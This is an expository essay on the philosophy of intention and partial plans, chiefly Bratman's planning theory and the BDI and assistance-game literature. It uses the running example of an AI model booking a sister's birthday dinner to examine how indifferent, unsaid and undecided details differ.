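# Intentions as Partial Plans, and What an Assistant Should Do with the Undecided Parts

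## What a partial plan is and how a detail can be missing from it

A partial plan is a plan that a person has adopted while leaving open some questions of means, timing or content. Someone who has decided to spend August in Portugal, but has not picked a town or bought a ticket, has a partial plan. Nearly all plans made more than a few minutes ahead are partial in this way. In philosophy the idea comes mainly from Michael Bratman, who in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans that organise a person's activities over time and with other people. When people ask another person or a machine for help, the plan they give usually has parts missing, and the helper has to deal with those parts in some way.

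Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Book a dinner for my sister's fortieth on Saturday, twelve people." The assistant could be a secretary or a piece of software; since August 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Yelp Lets Users Book Tables From Within ChatGPT* (2026), people have been able to reserve a restaurant table without leaving a chatbot conversation. The user has decided that there will be a dinner, whom it is for, the day and the number of guests. The user hasn't specified the restaurant, the hour, the price, the cake, who pays or whether the twelve include the sister. Each of these is a gap, which is a detail that the request leaves open but that someone must settle to carry out the request.

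### Indifferent, unsaid and undecided details

The first undecided detail is which table they get. The restaurant has two that seat twelve, one by the window and one along the back wall, and the user would be happy with either. This is an indifferent detail, meaning that any reasonable choice would satisfy the user. An unreasonable choice, such as splitting the party between two rooms, would not.

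Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, include this sort of indifferent detail in a toy problem where a human and a robot stack blocks together. The human wants one of two shapes and does not care where it stands or which way it faces, as long as it is upright. The researchers therefore count all positions and orientations as the same state, and the robot has nothing to learn about them. Someone still has to choose where to put the first block. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman has argued that people can decide between options they know to be equivalent, unlike Buridan's ass, the donkey stumped by two identical bales of hay. An assistant that takes the window table has made that sort of choice for the user, which is no evidence that the user prefers windows.

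The sister's nut allergy is different, because the user has known about it for thirty years and did not mention it. The user decided long ago that any meal for the sister has to be safe for her, which rules out some kitchens. An unsaid detail is one that the user has already decided but has not communicated. The answer exists before the assistant asks for it, so a wrong guess is a mistake about the user, however sensible the guess.

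Some experiments on AI assistants contain only this kind of gap. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), for example, starts from a complete written specification of a task, breaks it into small details, and weights each by how much it should affect the outcome. It then deletes some of the details to produce a short, natural-sounding request. A simulated user keeps the full specification and answers only what the assistant asks. The score is the weighted share of the original details that the assistant's work contains. This cleanly measures how well an assistant recovers missing information. Because the specification is complete, the simulated user never has anything left to decide.

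Real users often have undecided details in their plans, which are gaps they have not decided and are not indifferent about. In the example, the user has not thought about whether the dinner should be a surprise. The sister may love surprises or dread them, so once the question comes up, the user will want to think it over and perhaps call the sister's husband. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that software agents should help people construct preferences in such situations. It criticizes earlier research for tending to assume that users can supply any preference when asked.

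An assistant can also settle an undecided detail without noticing. If it sends a calendar invitation to all twelve guests, including the sister, the dinner can no longer be a surprise, even though nobody decided against making it one.

The restaurant should also not be two hundred miles away. The user never considered the distance, but would object at once if the assistant booked a table that far away. Such a condition is a background assumption. It differs from the allergy because the user never had it in mind, and from the surprise because the user needs no time to think before answering. It is harder to say whether the condition was part of what the user intended all along, and we can't settle it from this example.

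These cases look alike in the wording of the request, because the detail is absent in all of them. They differ in the user's state of mind, which varies between people and from one day to the next. If one of the guests uses a wheelchair, the choice of table starts to matter. If the user decided last week on a surprise and forgot to say so, the surprise is an unsaid detail, and the same request now calls for a different kind of help. The obvious way to tell the cases apart is to ask, because users tend to answer "either", "she can't eat nuts", "let me think" or "what? no", depending on the case. These replies are decent evidence but not conclusive, because a user who hesitates may only be trying to remember, and one who answers promptly may have just made the answer up.

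The distinction is easy to lose in practice. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) gives examples for sorting what an agent does not know into two classes. The "epistemic" class holds missing facts, such as an order number or a shop's returns policy. The "aleatoric" class holds choices the user has yet to make, such as which of two colours to buy, but it also includes users who say "I don't care" or "surprise me". That may do no harm when routing a customer-service query. In the dinner example, however, it would put the table and the surprise in the same class, although the user is content to leave the table to anybody and would mind a good deal about the surprise. Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) do keep the two apart, and in *How Systems Treat Intent* they use much the same three-way division to review 198 systems.

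There is some evidence that agents handle gaps badly. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of software agents on tasks with information left out, reports that agents comply less well when a task's constraints are unclear, and that they seldom ask about missing constraints. It advises users to state constraints before handing over the work: which data the agent may open, which operations it may perform, and which changes need approval. This advice is sensible, though the benchmark did not test it, and following it would have revealed the nut allergy. It helps less when a user has not yet wondered about a surprise, because users cannot state a decision they have not made.

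### Desire, intention and plan

A person can rationally have desires that conflict. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) gives the example of wanting to play basketball and wanting to finish a paper today, knowing he cannot do both. The user may likewise want to give the sister a party on Saturday and want to spend Saturday alone on the sofa.

An intention is a commitment to act. Someone who intended both to play basketball and to work on a paper, while believing that only one was possible, would be making a mistake, because intentions are meant to combine into a plan the person can carry out. On Bratman's account, even the strongest desire is not an intention. An intention controls what the person does when the time comes, the person tends to keep it without reconsidering it, and the person starts from it when reasoning about means. "Book a dinner" normally expresses an intention.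 "It might be nice to do something for my sister's fortieth" expresses a desire, and an assistant that reserved a table for twelve in response would have gone too far.

The word "plan" can mean either a recipe, which describes steps that would bring about some result, or the state of mind of a person who has adopted such steps. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) designed an architecture for artificial agents that kept recipes in a separate "plan library", and they reserved "plan" for what the agent has actually adopted. The distinction matters for assistants. An assistant may have a complete recipe for booking a large party into a restaurant on a Saturday night, including the deposit and the set menu, but the user's plan is still as partial as it was because the user has adopted none of those steps.

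Bratman and colleagues say that adopted plans can be partial in at least two ways. A plan is temporally partial when it covers some periods of time and not others. For example, a plan for the day might include a lecture in the morning, a meeting later on and collecting a child from school, but leave part of the afternoon free. A plan is structurally partial when the person has decided on an end but left the means for later. Their example is a woman who has decided to pick up a book at the bookshop but has not yet considered which route to take or which credit card to use. When she chooses a card, she adds a subplan, which is a more specific plan that fills in part of the larger one.

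A plan to spend all her cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to pay for the book in cash, but it need not conflict with a plan merely to buy the book, which leaves the means of payment open. The planner still has to fill in the means by the time they are needed, a requirement that Bratman and his co-authors call means-end coherence. The user's plan fails to meet this requirement if the eleven guests arrive on Saturday evening and there is no reservation.

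Structural partiality can go several levels down. *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) describes two people, Kate and Dan, who agree to cook dinner together. Kate is to make the appetiser. Her plan is still partial if she has decided on mushroom puffs but not chosen a recipe, or has chosen the recipe but not decided how to do some of the steps.

A request can leave out details that the plan behind it includes. In the dinner request, the user doesn't mention the allergy, but it is part of what they have settled. The user has neither mentioned nor settled the surprise or the choice of table, though they can leave the choice of table to someone else and never return to it.

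Intentions also differ in timing. Bratman separates the intention to start his car later today from the intention to start it now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) makes the same distinction using terms often credited to the philosopher John Searle. A prospective intention is about a future action, and an intention in action is one a person has while acting. Either can occur without the other. A person can wave an arm intentionally without having planned to. A person can also intend to review a book without having opened it, a condition Donald Davidson called pure intending. When the user writes to the assistant on Wednesday, the dinner is still an intention for the future, which is why so much of it can be undecided. By the time the user is at the dinner on Saturday, the hour and the place have been settled.

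Some philosophers who follow Elizabeth Anscombe, Michael Thompson among them, deny that the first of these is a separate state of mind. They hold that to intend something is already to be under way towards doing it, however faintly. On that view, the user was already under way towards Saturday's dinner by Wednesday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty for this view from intentions that leave a choice open. If I intend to drink wine or beer with dinner, it is hard to say which action I am now on the way to performing. Bratman starts instead from intentions for the future and their role in planning, where such open choices are normal.

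### Two questions about the gaps

A practical question is what the assistant should do with each kind of gap. It can pick something, ask, look for clues in the user's old messages, or leave the matter alone until the user raises it, and each has different drawbacks. An assistant that asked twenty questions about a dinner would be worse than no assistant, but a single question about allergies could keep the sister out of hospital.

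The other question is whether filling a gap means finding out what the user intends. People who build assistants often call this work "inferring intent". The phrase fits the allergy, because there is something to infer, but it is less clear what the assistant would be finding out in the case of the surprise. If filling a gap is a kind of discovery, an assistant with better evidence about the user should be trusted to fill more of them. But if it is a kind of decision, an assistant could know the user extremely well and still not be entitled to make it.

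There are four views of what a missing detail is, and they lead to different answers about what an assistant should do. According to the planning theory, an intention settles some questions and raises others, and a missing detail is a question the person has yet to answer. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), for example, Bratman intends to fly home on Sunday but still has to work out how to get to the airport. The second view, which Lazarski and Fernández Fisac state for the mathematical models known as assistance games, is that the human knows the goal and the machine must infer it, so a missing detail is a preference the machine has not yet inferred. The third view comes from the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who holds in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985) that plans are inherently vague and do not determine what people do, which they work out from the circumstances as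 they meet them. On the fourth view, whoever fills in a missing detail is using authority that the user has handed over. In another example from Grosz and Kraus, a mechanic uses such authority when Kate plans her car's maintenance and contracts out the oil change.

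## The planning theory: an intention settles some questions and poses others

Bratman gives two reasons why people make some decisions before the moment of acting. The first is that deliberation takes time, and the moment of acting is often a bad time for it. Someone who decides on Wednesday can let Wednesday's thinking shape what happens on Saturday. The second is that people need to coordinate with one another and with their own later actions. The guests, for example, can keep Saturday free only if somebody has already chosen that day.

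A plan helps in these ways only if it lasts. If the user reconsidered the dinner every time the phone rang, nobody could rely on the plan, and it would save the user no thinking. But people know little about the future, and Bratman and colleagues conclude that detailed plans for the distant future are seldom worth the trouble. Plans should therefore be both stable and partial. A partial plan is also easier to keep stable, because a plan that names no restaurant doesn't have to change when one closes.

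The woman in the bookshop example can set off without having decided on her route or credit card. Bratman and colleagues contrast this with older planning programs such as NOAH, which produced partial plans only as steps toward a complete one. They propose that an agent should act on a partial plan and fill in the rest along the way.

### Consistency, means-end coherence and stability

The demand for consistency has a weak and a strong form. A person's intentions are weakly consistent if they could all go into one plan without contradiction, and strongly consistent if that plan could also succeed if the person's beliefs were true. If the user intends to host the dinner at eight and be on a flight at eight, but believes that nobody can do both, the intentions fail the strong test. Bratman defends the demand on the practical ground that plans with this fault are no use for coordination.

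The demand applies to intentions, not to everything a person tries to do. Bratman imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. The games are hard, there is a reward for hitting either target, and he knows that the machines are linked so that he can't hit both. Trying for both is sensible, and if he hits the first target through skill, he hits it intentionally. But if trying to hit a target meant intending to hit it, he would be irrational, because he would have two intentions that he knew were incompatible. Bratman concludes that people can do a thing intentionally without having had an intention to do exactly that. Likewise, the user might ask two restaurants to hold a table while meaning to keep only one, and an observer who took each call as a sign of a separate intention would wrongly conclude that the user planned to have two dinners.

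Means-end coherence requires a planner to settle how to carry out an intention in time to act on it. In Bratman's example, he plans to fly home on Sunday, so he needs a way to get from his hotel to the airport. He could take the afternoon limousine, but he plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules it out without considering how comfortable it is. He then chooses between a cab and a bus after the meeting, weighing speed and convenience against cost. His plans determine which question he has to answer and which options he considers, and he uses his desires and beliefs to choose among those options.

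Bratman says intentions supply "framework reasons". They determine which options are relevant and which are admissible, but they don't count in favour of an option the way speed counts in favour of the cab. If they did, people could give themselves a good reason to do something foolish simply by deciding to do it.

Stability is harder to state as a rule, because people should sometimes change their minds. Suppose someone has chosen the theatre over a piano concert, and finds on arrival that the tickets cost more than expected, or hears about a string quartet playing nearby. Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report, which has no special authority once the facts it rests on turn out to be wrong. Bratman thinks this overlooks the time that reconsidering takes and the need to rearrange other things the person has already planned around the theatre. Reconsidering is worthwhile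 only if it would lead to a change of plan and the gain from the change would outweigh the time and effort spent thinking.

Nobody can check that condition every time, because checking is itself a kind of deliberation. Bratman argues that people rely instead on habits about when to reconsider, and that failing to reconsider is reasonable if it comes from a habit that serves the person well in the long run. Someone can therefore reasonably carry out an intention that they would, just as reasonably, have given up had they stopped to think. But a person who comes to believe that the theatre has burned down can't go on intending to see a play in it, whatever their habits.

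### The 1988 architecture

Bratman, Israel and Pollack turned this account into a design for an artificial agent, an early belief-desire-intention architecture, which represents an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions separately. Their paper gives only an outline of the reasoning component and lists the procedures that a builder would still have to supply. To see how the design works, suppose that the user is arranging the sister's dinner alone and has not chosen a restaurant.

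A process called the means-end reasoner takes a partial plan and proposes subplans that would complete it. For the dinner, it might propose a Thai restaurant, an Italian one, a pub across town and the user's flat. It can run at any time but must run before the plan becomes incoherent. To get a table for twelve on a Saturday night, it probably has to run by Thursday.

The proposals then go through a compatibility filter, which removes any that conflict with the agent's existing plans and beliefs. The Thai kitchen cooks with peanuts, and the user plans to serve a meal the sister can eat. The pub has a table only at five, when the user plans to be at a daughter's football match. The filter removes both, however good the food is. To be worth having, the filter must take much less computation than full deliberation. Bratman and colleagues suggest simple checks, such as whether two activities overlap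 in time and place, and accept that these make mistakes. A "leaky" filter lets through some options that conflict with the plan, and a "clogged" one blocks some that don't. For example, a filter that removed every Asian restaurant because of the allergy would be badly clogged.

The Italian restaurant and the flat remain, and the deliberation process weighs them. The flat is cheaper, but somebody would have to cook for twelve. If the user settles on the restaurant, the intention to book it joins the plan and raises further questions about the hour, the deposit and the menu. If the restaurant later cancels, the larger plan again lacks a means, and the means-end reasoner starts over.

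Some options come from outside the plan. On Thursday the user hears that the sister's favourite restaurant, normally full for months, has had a cancellation on Friday. The opportunity analyser turns this news into an option, but the compatibility filter blocks it because Friday conflicts with the plan for Saturday. A filter override runs alongside the filter and lets a blocked option through if it meets certain conditions. Unless one of those conditions is met, the user never weighs Friday against Saturday. If one is met, the user reconsiders Saturday and may well keep it, since the guests have left that day free.

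It is hard to decide how sensitive the override should be. The paper illustrates this with an imaginary repair robot, Rosie, who sets out to replace the picture tube in a faulty computer terminal. In one version, she arrives to find that somebody has merely turned the contrast down. She reconsiders, turns it up and saves the price of a tube. In another, she finds that the old tube can be repaired. Repair turns out to be slightly better than replacement, but working this out takes more effort than the improvement is worth. In a third, she ignores a spare tube in the room that is slightly better than the one she brought. She is right to ignore it if comparing the two would have kept her from more important work, even though she installs the worse tube.

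No setting of the override avoids every mistake. If Rosie reconsiders more readily, she misses fewer opportunities but wastes more deliberation. Researchers later studied this trade-off by experiment. A perfect override would make an agent deliberate about a conflicting option only when doing so would lead to a worthwhile change. But then, according to a footnote, the deliberation would be pointless, and the agent might as well take the new option at once.

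### Intention as a persistent goal

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque gave the theory a logical form in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990). They wanted to state exactly when an agent may drop a goal, and they defined intention in terms of a persistent goal. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) sets out the definition in three parts for an agent whose persistent goal is some outcome φ.

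The first part is that the agent has chosen that φ should be true later, and the second is that the agent believes φ is not true yet. The third part is the commitment. The agent must not stop choosing φ until the agent believes either that φ is true or that it never will be. If φ is "my sister has had her birthday dinner", the user may stop pursuing it once they believe the dinner has happened or can't happen.

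An intention to perform an action is then a persistent goal of having done the action immediately after believing that one was about to do it. The clause about belief excludes accidents. If the user's phone dials the restaurant from a pocket and a waiter books a table in response, the user has a reservation but has not carried out an intention to make one.

This commitment is stricter than Bratman's stability. On the bare definition, the user may not drop the dinner even if the sister would rather spend the weekend at the seaside, since the dinner is neither finished nor impossible. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, describe such an agent as fanatically committed. Cohen and Levesque also allow an agent to hold an intention relative to other beliefs and goals. The user could intend the dinner relative to the belief that the sister wants one,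 and give it up if they stop believing this.

The more serious problem concerns partial plans. The computer scientist Munindar Singh pointed out in 1992 that the definition of intending an action requires the agent to know every step in advance. Creel and colleagues explain that, on this definition, an agent who works out some of the steps along the way can't satisfy the intention, even if everything turns out as hoped. Almost nobody planning a party knows every step in advance. Singh also showed that the definition requires an agent with two intentions to know beforehand how to interleave the steps of both.

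Creel and colleagues respond by splitting the definition in two. In the weak sense, an agent intends an outcome if committed to bringing it about by some action, with or without a plan. In the strong sense, the agent also believes that a particular course of action is under way and will produce the outcome. On Wednesday the user intends the dinner only in the weak sense, which is enough. This removes the objection but leaves out much of what interested Bratman. A user who has fixed the day and the number of guests is further along than one who has fixed nothing, but neither definition distinguishes between them.

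### Filling in a plan down to the movement

People who have settled the restaurant, the hour and the menu have left open a good deal of what they will do on Saturday. Searle's intention in action, which causes and guides the movement itself, settles more of what they will do. Pacherie (2000), in *The content of intentions*, quotes Searle's remark that in real life the intention in action is "much more determinate" than the intention formed beforehand.

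*The phenomenology of action* (Pacherie, 2008) distinguishes three levels of intention. Suppose the user intends to propose a toast after the main course. This is a distal intention, which the user can form days ahead, in general terms, without knowing where anyone will sit. When the waiter clears the plates, the user sees that the table is quiet and a glass is within reach, and forms a proximal intention to pick up that glass now. A motor intention then fixes the path of the hand and the shape of the grip. The grip depends partly on what comes next, since people grasp a cup differently to drink from it than to turn it upside down. Each level fills in what the one above it left open, and on Pacherie's account all three stay in force until the action ends.

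People have little control over the last part. Pacherie describes an experiment by Pisella, Arzi and Rossetti (1998) in which subjects pointed at a green target that sometimes jumped, changed colour or did both as their hand began to move. They were told to follow the target if it only jumped, but to stop if it changed colour, whether or not it also jumped. When it did both within a window of about 200 to 290 milliseconds, subjects made very fast corrections and pointed at the new position, against their instructions. Pacherie takes this as evidence that motor intentions are not wholly under the control of the intention above them. In other pointing experiments she cites, subjects corrected their aim accurately without noticing that the target had moved or that they had changed course. So some details of an action are settled without the person deciding them or being able to report them.

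Philosophers disagree about whether this lowest level consists of intentions at all. Pacherie argues that it does, because motor representations stand for goals and means and bring about what they represent. Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2014), in *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action*, resist treating motor representation as merely a variety of intention. Brozzo, in *Motor Intentions*, argues that some of Pacherie's motor intentions break the constraints that intentions should meet.

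Brozzo also denies that planning and acting need two kinds of intention. In *Against the Distinction Between Intentions for the Future and Intentions for the Present* (2021), she argues that an intention formed on Monday to swim the Channel on Tuesday has to last until the swimmer reaches the other side, because without it the swimmer would climb into the boat. The same intention can therefore guide both the planning and the swim. She also considers someone who intends to go to a concert and then fills in the plan by deciding to go by horse-drawn carriage. Most people in that position would still intend to go if the carriage broke down, but a fastidious person may intend to go by carriage or not at all. Their plans look the same, but the fastidious person has no separate commitment to the concert. Similarly, a user who has picked the Italian restaurant usually still intends to have dinner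 if the restaurant floods, though an assistant can't tell this from the booking.

### When the end itself is undecided

In the examples so far, the person already understands the end that the means serve. Bratman knows what it is to be in San Francisco, and the woman knows what it is to have the book. The user's larger aim is vaguer. Suppose it is to give the sister a proper fortieth birthday. A table for twelve may be part of that, but the user has not worked out what a proper fortieth would be for her.

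Aristotle wrote that people deliberate about what promotes their ends and not about the ends themselves. Aurel Kolnai denied this in *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962). David Wiggins argued in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1976) that Aristotle's phrase covers the parts of an end as well as the means to it. Wiggins observed that someone who wants an interesting holiday or an amusing evening mainly lacks a description of something achievable that would count as one, rather than knowledge about what causes what. The person needs that description before they can look for means.

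Henry Richardson developed the idea in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). Roughly, a narrower end specifies a wider one if achieving the narrower end would be a way of achieving the wider one, and if it adds details such as who, when, where or how. "An evening with the friends she has had since school" specifies "a proper fortieth", and so does "a weekend at the seaside with her husband and no speeches". For Richardson, people choose between such specifications by asking how well each fits with the rest of what they care about, and they may revise the wider end as they go.

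The surprise shows why means-end reasoning is not enough. The sister has to get to the restaurant, so the means-end reasoner would flag the question of how. The user could invite her, or her husband could bring her on a pretext. Either would get her there, but she would have a different kind of evening in each case, and the user has not decided which kind it should be. The deliberation process in the 1988 design can weigh the two options by the user's desires, but the user doesn't yet have a desire that favors one over the other.

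A surprise could also reasonably be called a means, because it would be part of what makes the evening a proper celebration. Philosophers call this a constitutive means, but calling it that doesn't help the user decide whether to choose it. With ordinary means, a person can ask whether the step would produce the result, but here the user is still deciding what the result should be.

The planning theory allows this kind of filling in. Bratman speaks of completing plans with means, preliminary steps "and the like", which could include specifications. Once the user has adopted a specification, it works like any other intention. For example, a user who decides on an evening with old school friends then has to work out how to find them, and can rule out a table for two. The theory is less informative about how a person arrives at the specification, and the 1988 architecture has no component for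 producing one.

### Disputes about the norms

Some philosophers, called cognitivists, agree that something is wrong with a user who intends the dinner and never books a table, but think the fault lies in the user's beliefs. They start from Gilbert Harman's observation that people who intend to do something generally believe they will do it, which is why "I plan to retire by winning the lottery" is a joke. If the user believes that the dinner will happen, that it can't happen without a reservation, and that there will be no reservation, those beliefs contradict one another. Cognitivists conclude that the demand for means-end coherence is the ordinary demand for consistent beliefs, and that planning needs no norm of its own.

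Millgram, in a review of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a 2018 collection of Bratman's essays, reports Bratman's main reply, which is that people can be wrong about what they intend. Suppose the user believes they have decided to ring the restaurant tomorrow, but they haven't actually decided to. The user believes that there will be a dinner, that it depends on a phone call, and that the call will take place. These beliefs are consistent, but the plan still lacks a means it needs. If that is a failure of rationality, the demand for consistent beliefs can't explain it. This is a good counterexample to the simple form of cognitivism, though a cognitivist could still answer that the user is rational and lacks only self-knowledge.

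Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny deny that any such norm exists, and Raz calls it a myth. On Raz's view, if the dinner is worth having, the user already has reason to take steps that would help bring it about. If it isn't, deciding on it creates no reason to book a table. Kolodny argues that when a person's intentions clash, at least one of them is an intention that the person's reasons didn't support anyway. Someone who followed those reasons would avoid the clash without thinking about coherence.

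Choices between equally good options are a problem for this view, and partial plans contain many of them. The user has sufficient reason to take either the window table or the one along the back wall. Neither intention is a mistake on its own, but a user who intended to seat the whole party at each table would be confused. A myth theorist can say that the user has good reason not to hold both intentions, because holding both would interfere with the dinner. But a theorist who says this comes close to accepting Bratman's practical case for consistency.

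Bratman's practical case uses the benefits of planning to justify a general policy of sticking to plans, but sometimes a person knows that departing from the policy would do more good. Keeping to it then looks like what Millgram calls plan-worship. Bratman therefore added a second argument. In his *Précis of Michael E. Bratman, Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, he holds that the norms track the conditions under which a planning agent governs itself, both at a moment and over time. They matter partly because people have the end of governing their own lives, which he calls "entrenched, though contingent". That end gives a person some reason to respect the norms on each occasion, even when breaking them would be convenient.

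Millgram doubts that the end is so widespread. People have children and take jobs under capricious bosses, and with mobile phones they rearrange their days almost by the minute. He also finds the argument circular, because it appeals to an end, and myth theorists, who deny that having an end gives anyone a reason, will not be persuaded by that. He prefers to read Bratman as saying instead that until a person's ends and means line up, there is no fact about where the person stands. If the user insists on the dinner but refuses every possible way of holding it, it is hard to say whether the user is for or against it.

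Millgram also complains that the debate concentrates on cases with exactly one means to an end, where the argument looks like a simple deduction. Such cases are rare, because there are usually several ways to get something done, and some further fact can always count against any of them. For example, a convenient place to pass the time may turn out to serve terrible pizza. Partial plans are normally like this. Means-end coherence requires the user to choose an adequate restaurant in time, but the user can't deduce which one from the intention to hold a dinner.

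His strongest objection concerns people who carry out plans that are not their own. A battalion commander acting on orders has to fill in the plan with workable means, and if he doesn't, he seems to fail in the same way as someone who mismanages their own affairs. Self-government doesn't obviously explain his failure, but Bratman's older argument does, because the commander also has limited time and other people depending on what he will do. It also covers a secretary or a program arranging the sister's dinner, whether or not either has an interest in self-government.

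## The view that missing details are hidden preferences to be inferred

On the planning theory, a missing detail is something the user hasn't decided yet. Many computer scientists instead assume that the user already has a preference about it, which the assistant doesn't know. They model the user as having a goal or, more generally, a reward function, which assigns a value to every possible outcome. The assistant infers this function from the user's words and actions.

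The best argument for this picture is that people can prefer one outcome to another without having considered either. The user may never have heard of a certain Greek restaurant, but given the user's budget and the sister's dislike of loud music, they might both be happier there than anywhere else in town. A reward function assigns a value even to dinners that nobody has thought of yet, so the user may have preferences about details that the plan leaves open.

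People also rely on this kind of inference all the time. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who says "Can you hold that door?" The sentence doesn't specify which door, but a listener who can see where the speaker is heading usually knows.

### Choosing a restaurant by Bayes' rule

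Suppose three restaurants, one Italian, one French and one Greek, have a table for twelve on Saturday and a kitchen that is safe for the sister. The assistant assumes that the user wants a particular one of them, though the user may not have a favourite yet. Based on past bookings, it assigns a starting probability, or prior, of 0.5 to the Italian restaurant and 0.25 to each of the others.

The user then adds "somewhere we can hear each other" to the request. For each restaurant, the assistant estimates the likelihood, which is the probability that the user would write this if they wanted that restaurant. It estimates 0.1 for the Italian, which is loud, 0.5 for the French and 0.4 for the Greek. Next, the user looks up parking by the river, where the French and Greek restaurants are. The assistant estimates the likelihood of this search as 0.4 for each of those and 0.2 for the Italian, since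 people also park by the river for other reasons.

Bayes' rule combines them into a posterior, which is the probability of each goal g given the message u and the action a:

P(g | u, a) = P(u | g) × P(a | g) × P(g) / P(u, a)

The assistant multiplies the three numbers on top for each restaurant, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the results add up to 1. Multiplying the two likelihoods assumes that, for a user with a given goal, writing the message doesn't change the probability of the search.

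| Restaurant | Prior | Likelihood of message | Likelihood of search | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| French | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Greek | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.4 |

The French restaurant is now the most probable, but some wrong bookings are worse than others. Say that the right restaurant is worth 10 to the user. The French one is expensive, so it is worth only 2 to a user who wanted somewhere else. The Greek one is a decent second choice for anybody and is worth 6. The Italian one, being loud, is worth 3. The assistant weights these values by the posterior:

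- French: 0.5 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 = 6.0
- Greek: 0.4 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.1 × 6 = 7.6
- Italian: 0.1 × 10 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.7

The assistant books the Greek restaurant, although the user more probably wants the French one. The choice depends on the values as much as on the probabilities. If the Greek restaurant were worth only 2 as a second choice, its total would drop to 5.2 and the assistant would book the French one.

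*MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines the assistant's policy as a mixture of what it would do for each possible goal, weighted by that goal's probability, unlike systems in this tradition that choose the act with the highest expected value. Taken literally, that policy would book the French restaurant half the time and the loud Italian one a tenth of the time.

### Assistance games

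In the restaurant example, the user leaves clues without thinking about the assistant. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the two as partners in a game, now usually called an assistance game. The reward function contains parameters, written θ, that represent what the human wants. Only the human observes θ at the start, but both the human and the robot know the prior probability of each value. At every step, both see the state of the world, act, and receive the same reward. The best pair of strategies has the highest expected total reward, with later rewards discounted.

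The robot aims to maximise the human's reward without acquiring the human's tastes. In the researchers' example, a robot that sees somebody craving coffee in the morning should learn to make coffee, not to want it. The researchers also proved that the robot can play optimally by tracking only the current state and its belief about θ. This makes the game much easier to solve than most games in which two partners hold different information, though it can still be very hard.

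Because the reward is shared, the human has a reason to teach the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with a game about office supplies, in which θ runs from 0, for someone who values only staples, to 1, for someone who values only paperclips. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either ninety of one kind or fifty of each. A human with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so someone working alone would make two staples. But the robot would interpret two staples as a strong preference and make ninety more, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, the robot makes fifty of each, worth 50, so the human gives up 0.02 in the first step and gains 4.1 in the second.

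A person who knows that an assistant is learning from them should sometimes act less efficiently to be better understood. For example, a user might send the assistant a link to a menu they have already read. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note that the human's best strategy in general depends on what the robot currently believes, which the human can work out if both start from the same prior. People do point things out for a listener's benefit, but few users will know exactly what an assistant's prior is.

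For years researchers could solve only assistance games with around ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one in the video game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. The human wants to build a particular house, but the assistant can't see the design. Each block that either of them places or removes correctly earns a point, and each mistake loses one. A standard reinforcement learning method learned to build almost nothing, because its early guesses were mostly wrong and lost points. In the researchers' own method, a neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next, and a separate search procedure uses those predictions to plan the assistant's actions.

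The researchers tested the assistant with a simulated human based on recordings of five real players. The simulated human placed or broke 245 blocks per house when working alone and 179 with the assistant, and slightly more of the house was finished with the assistant. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper reduced the number only to 241. Real players rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant at 1.7 and an expert human at 4.0. They particularly liked how the new assistant learned from corrections. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them. This is good evidence that the approach can work with an enormous number of goals. It is weaker evidence about people who are still designing the house, because the researchers had chosen the house that the players were building.

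### Inferring a goal from an unfinished plan

To use actions as evidence, an assistant needs some idea of how people with a given goal behave. Inverse planning uses a planner to predict what someone would do in pursuit of each possible goal, then compares these predictions with what the person did. Many versions assume that people act efficiently apart from random slips. This assumption works badly for someone with a partial plan, who may start sensibly and discover a problem halfway.

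Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built partial planning into the model, citing Bratman's 1987 book for the idea that partial plans are intentions. Their simulated person has one goal throughout. The person draws a random search budget, which limits how many possible situations they consider, and searches until it runs out. They then adopt a plan that leads to some promising point on the way to the goal, and follow it without further thought until it ends or they meet something unexpected. Then they draw a new budget and plan again.

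The observer keeps many hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. As the person acts, the observer gives more weight to hypotheses that predicted the action, and extends a plan only when it has no steps left. The total weight on each goal approximates its posterior probability.

The researchers tested this on puzzles in which someone walks through a maze to reach one of three gems, using keys that each open one door. In one puzzle, the person uses up a key to get nearer the blue gem and so can never reach it. The program still infers that they wanted the blue gem. Eight people judged ten such walks, and their average judgments had a correlation of 0.89 with the program's, but only 0.51 with those of a rival program that attributed inefficiency to random slips. When a person turned back to fetch a forgotten key, the rival program treated this partly as a slip and kept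 inferring the wrong gem.

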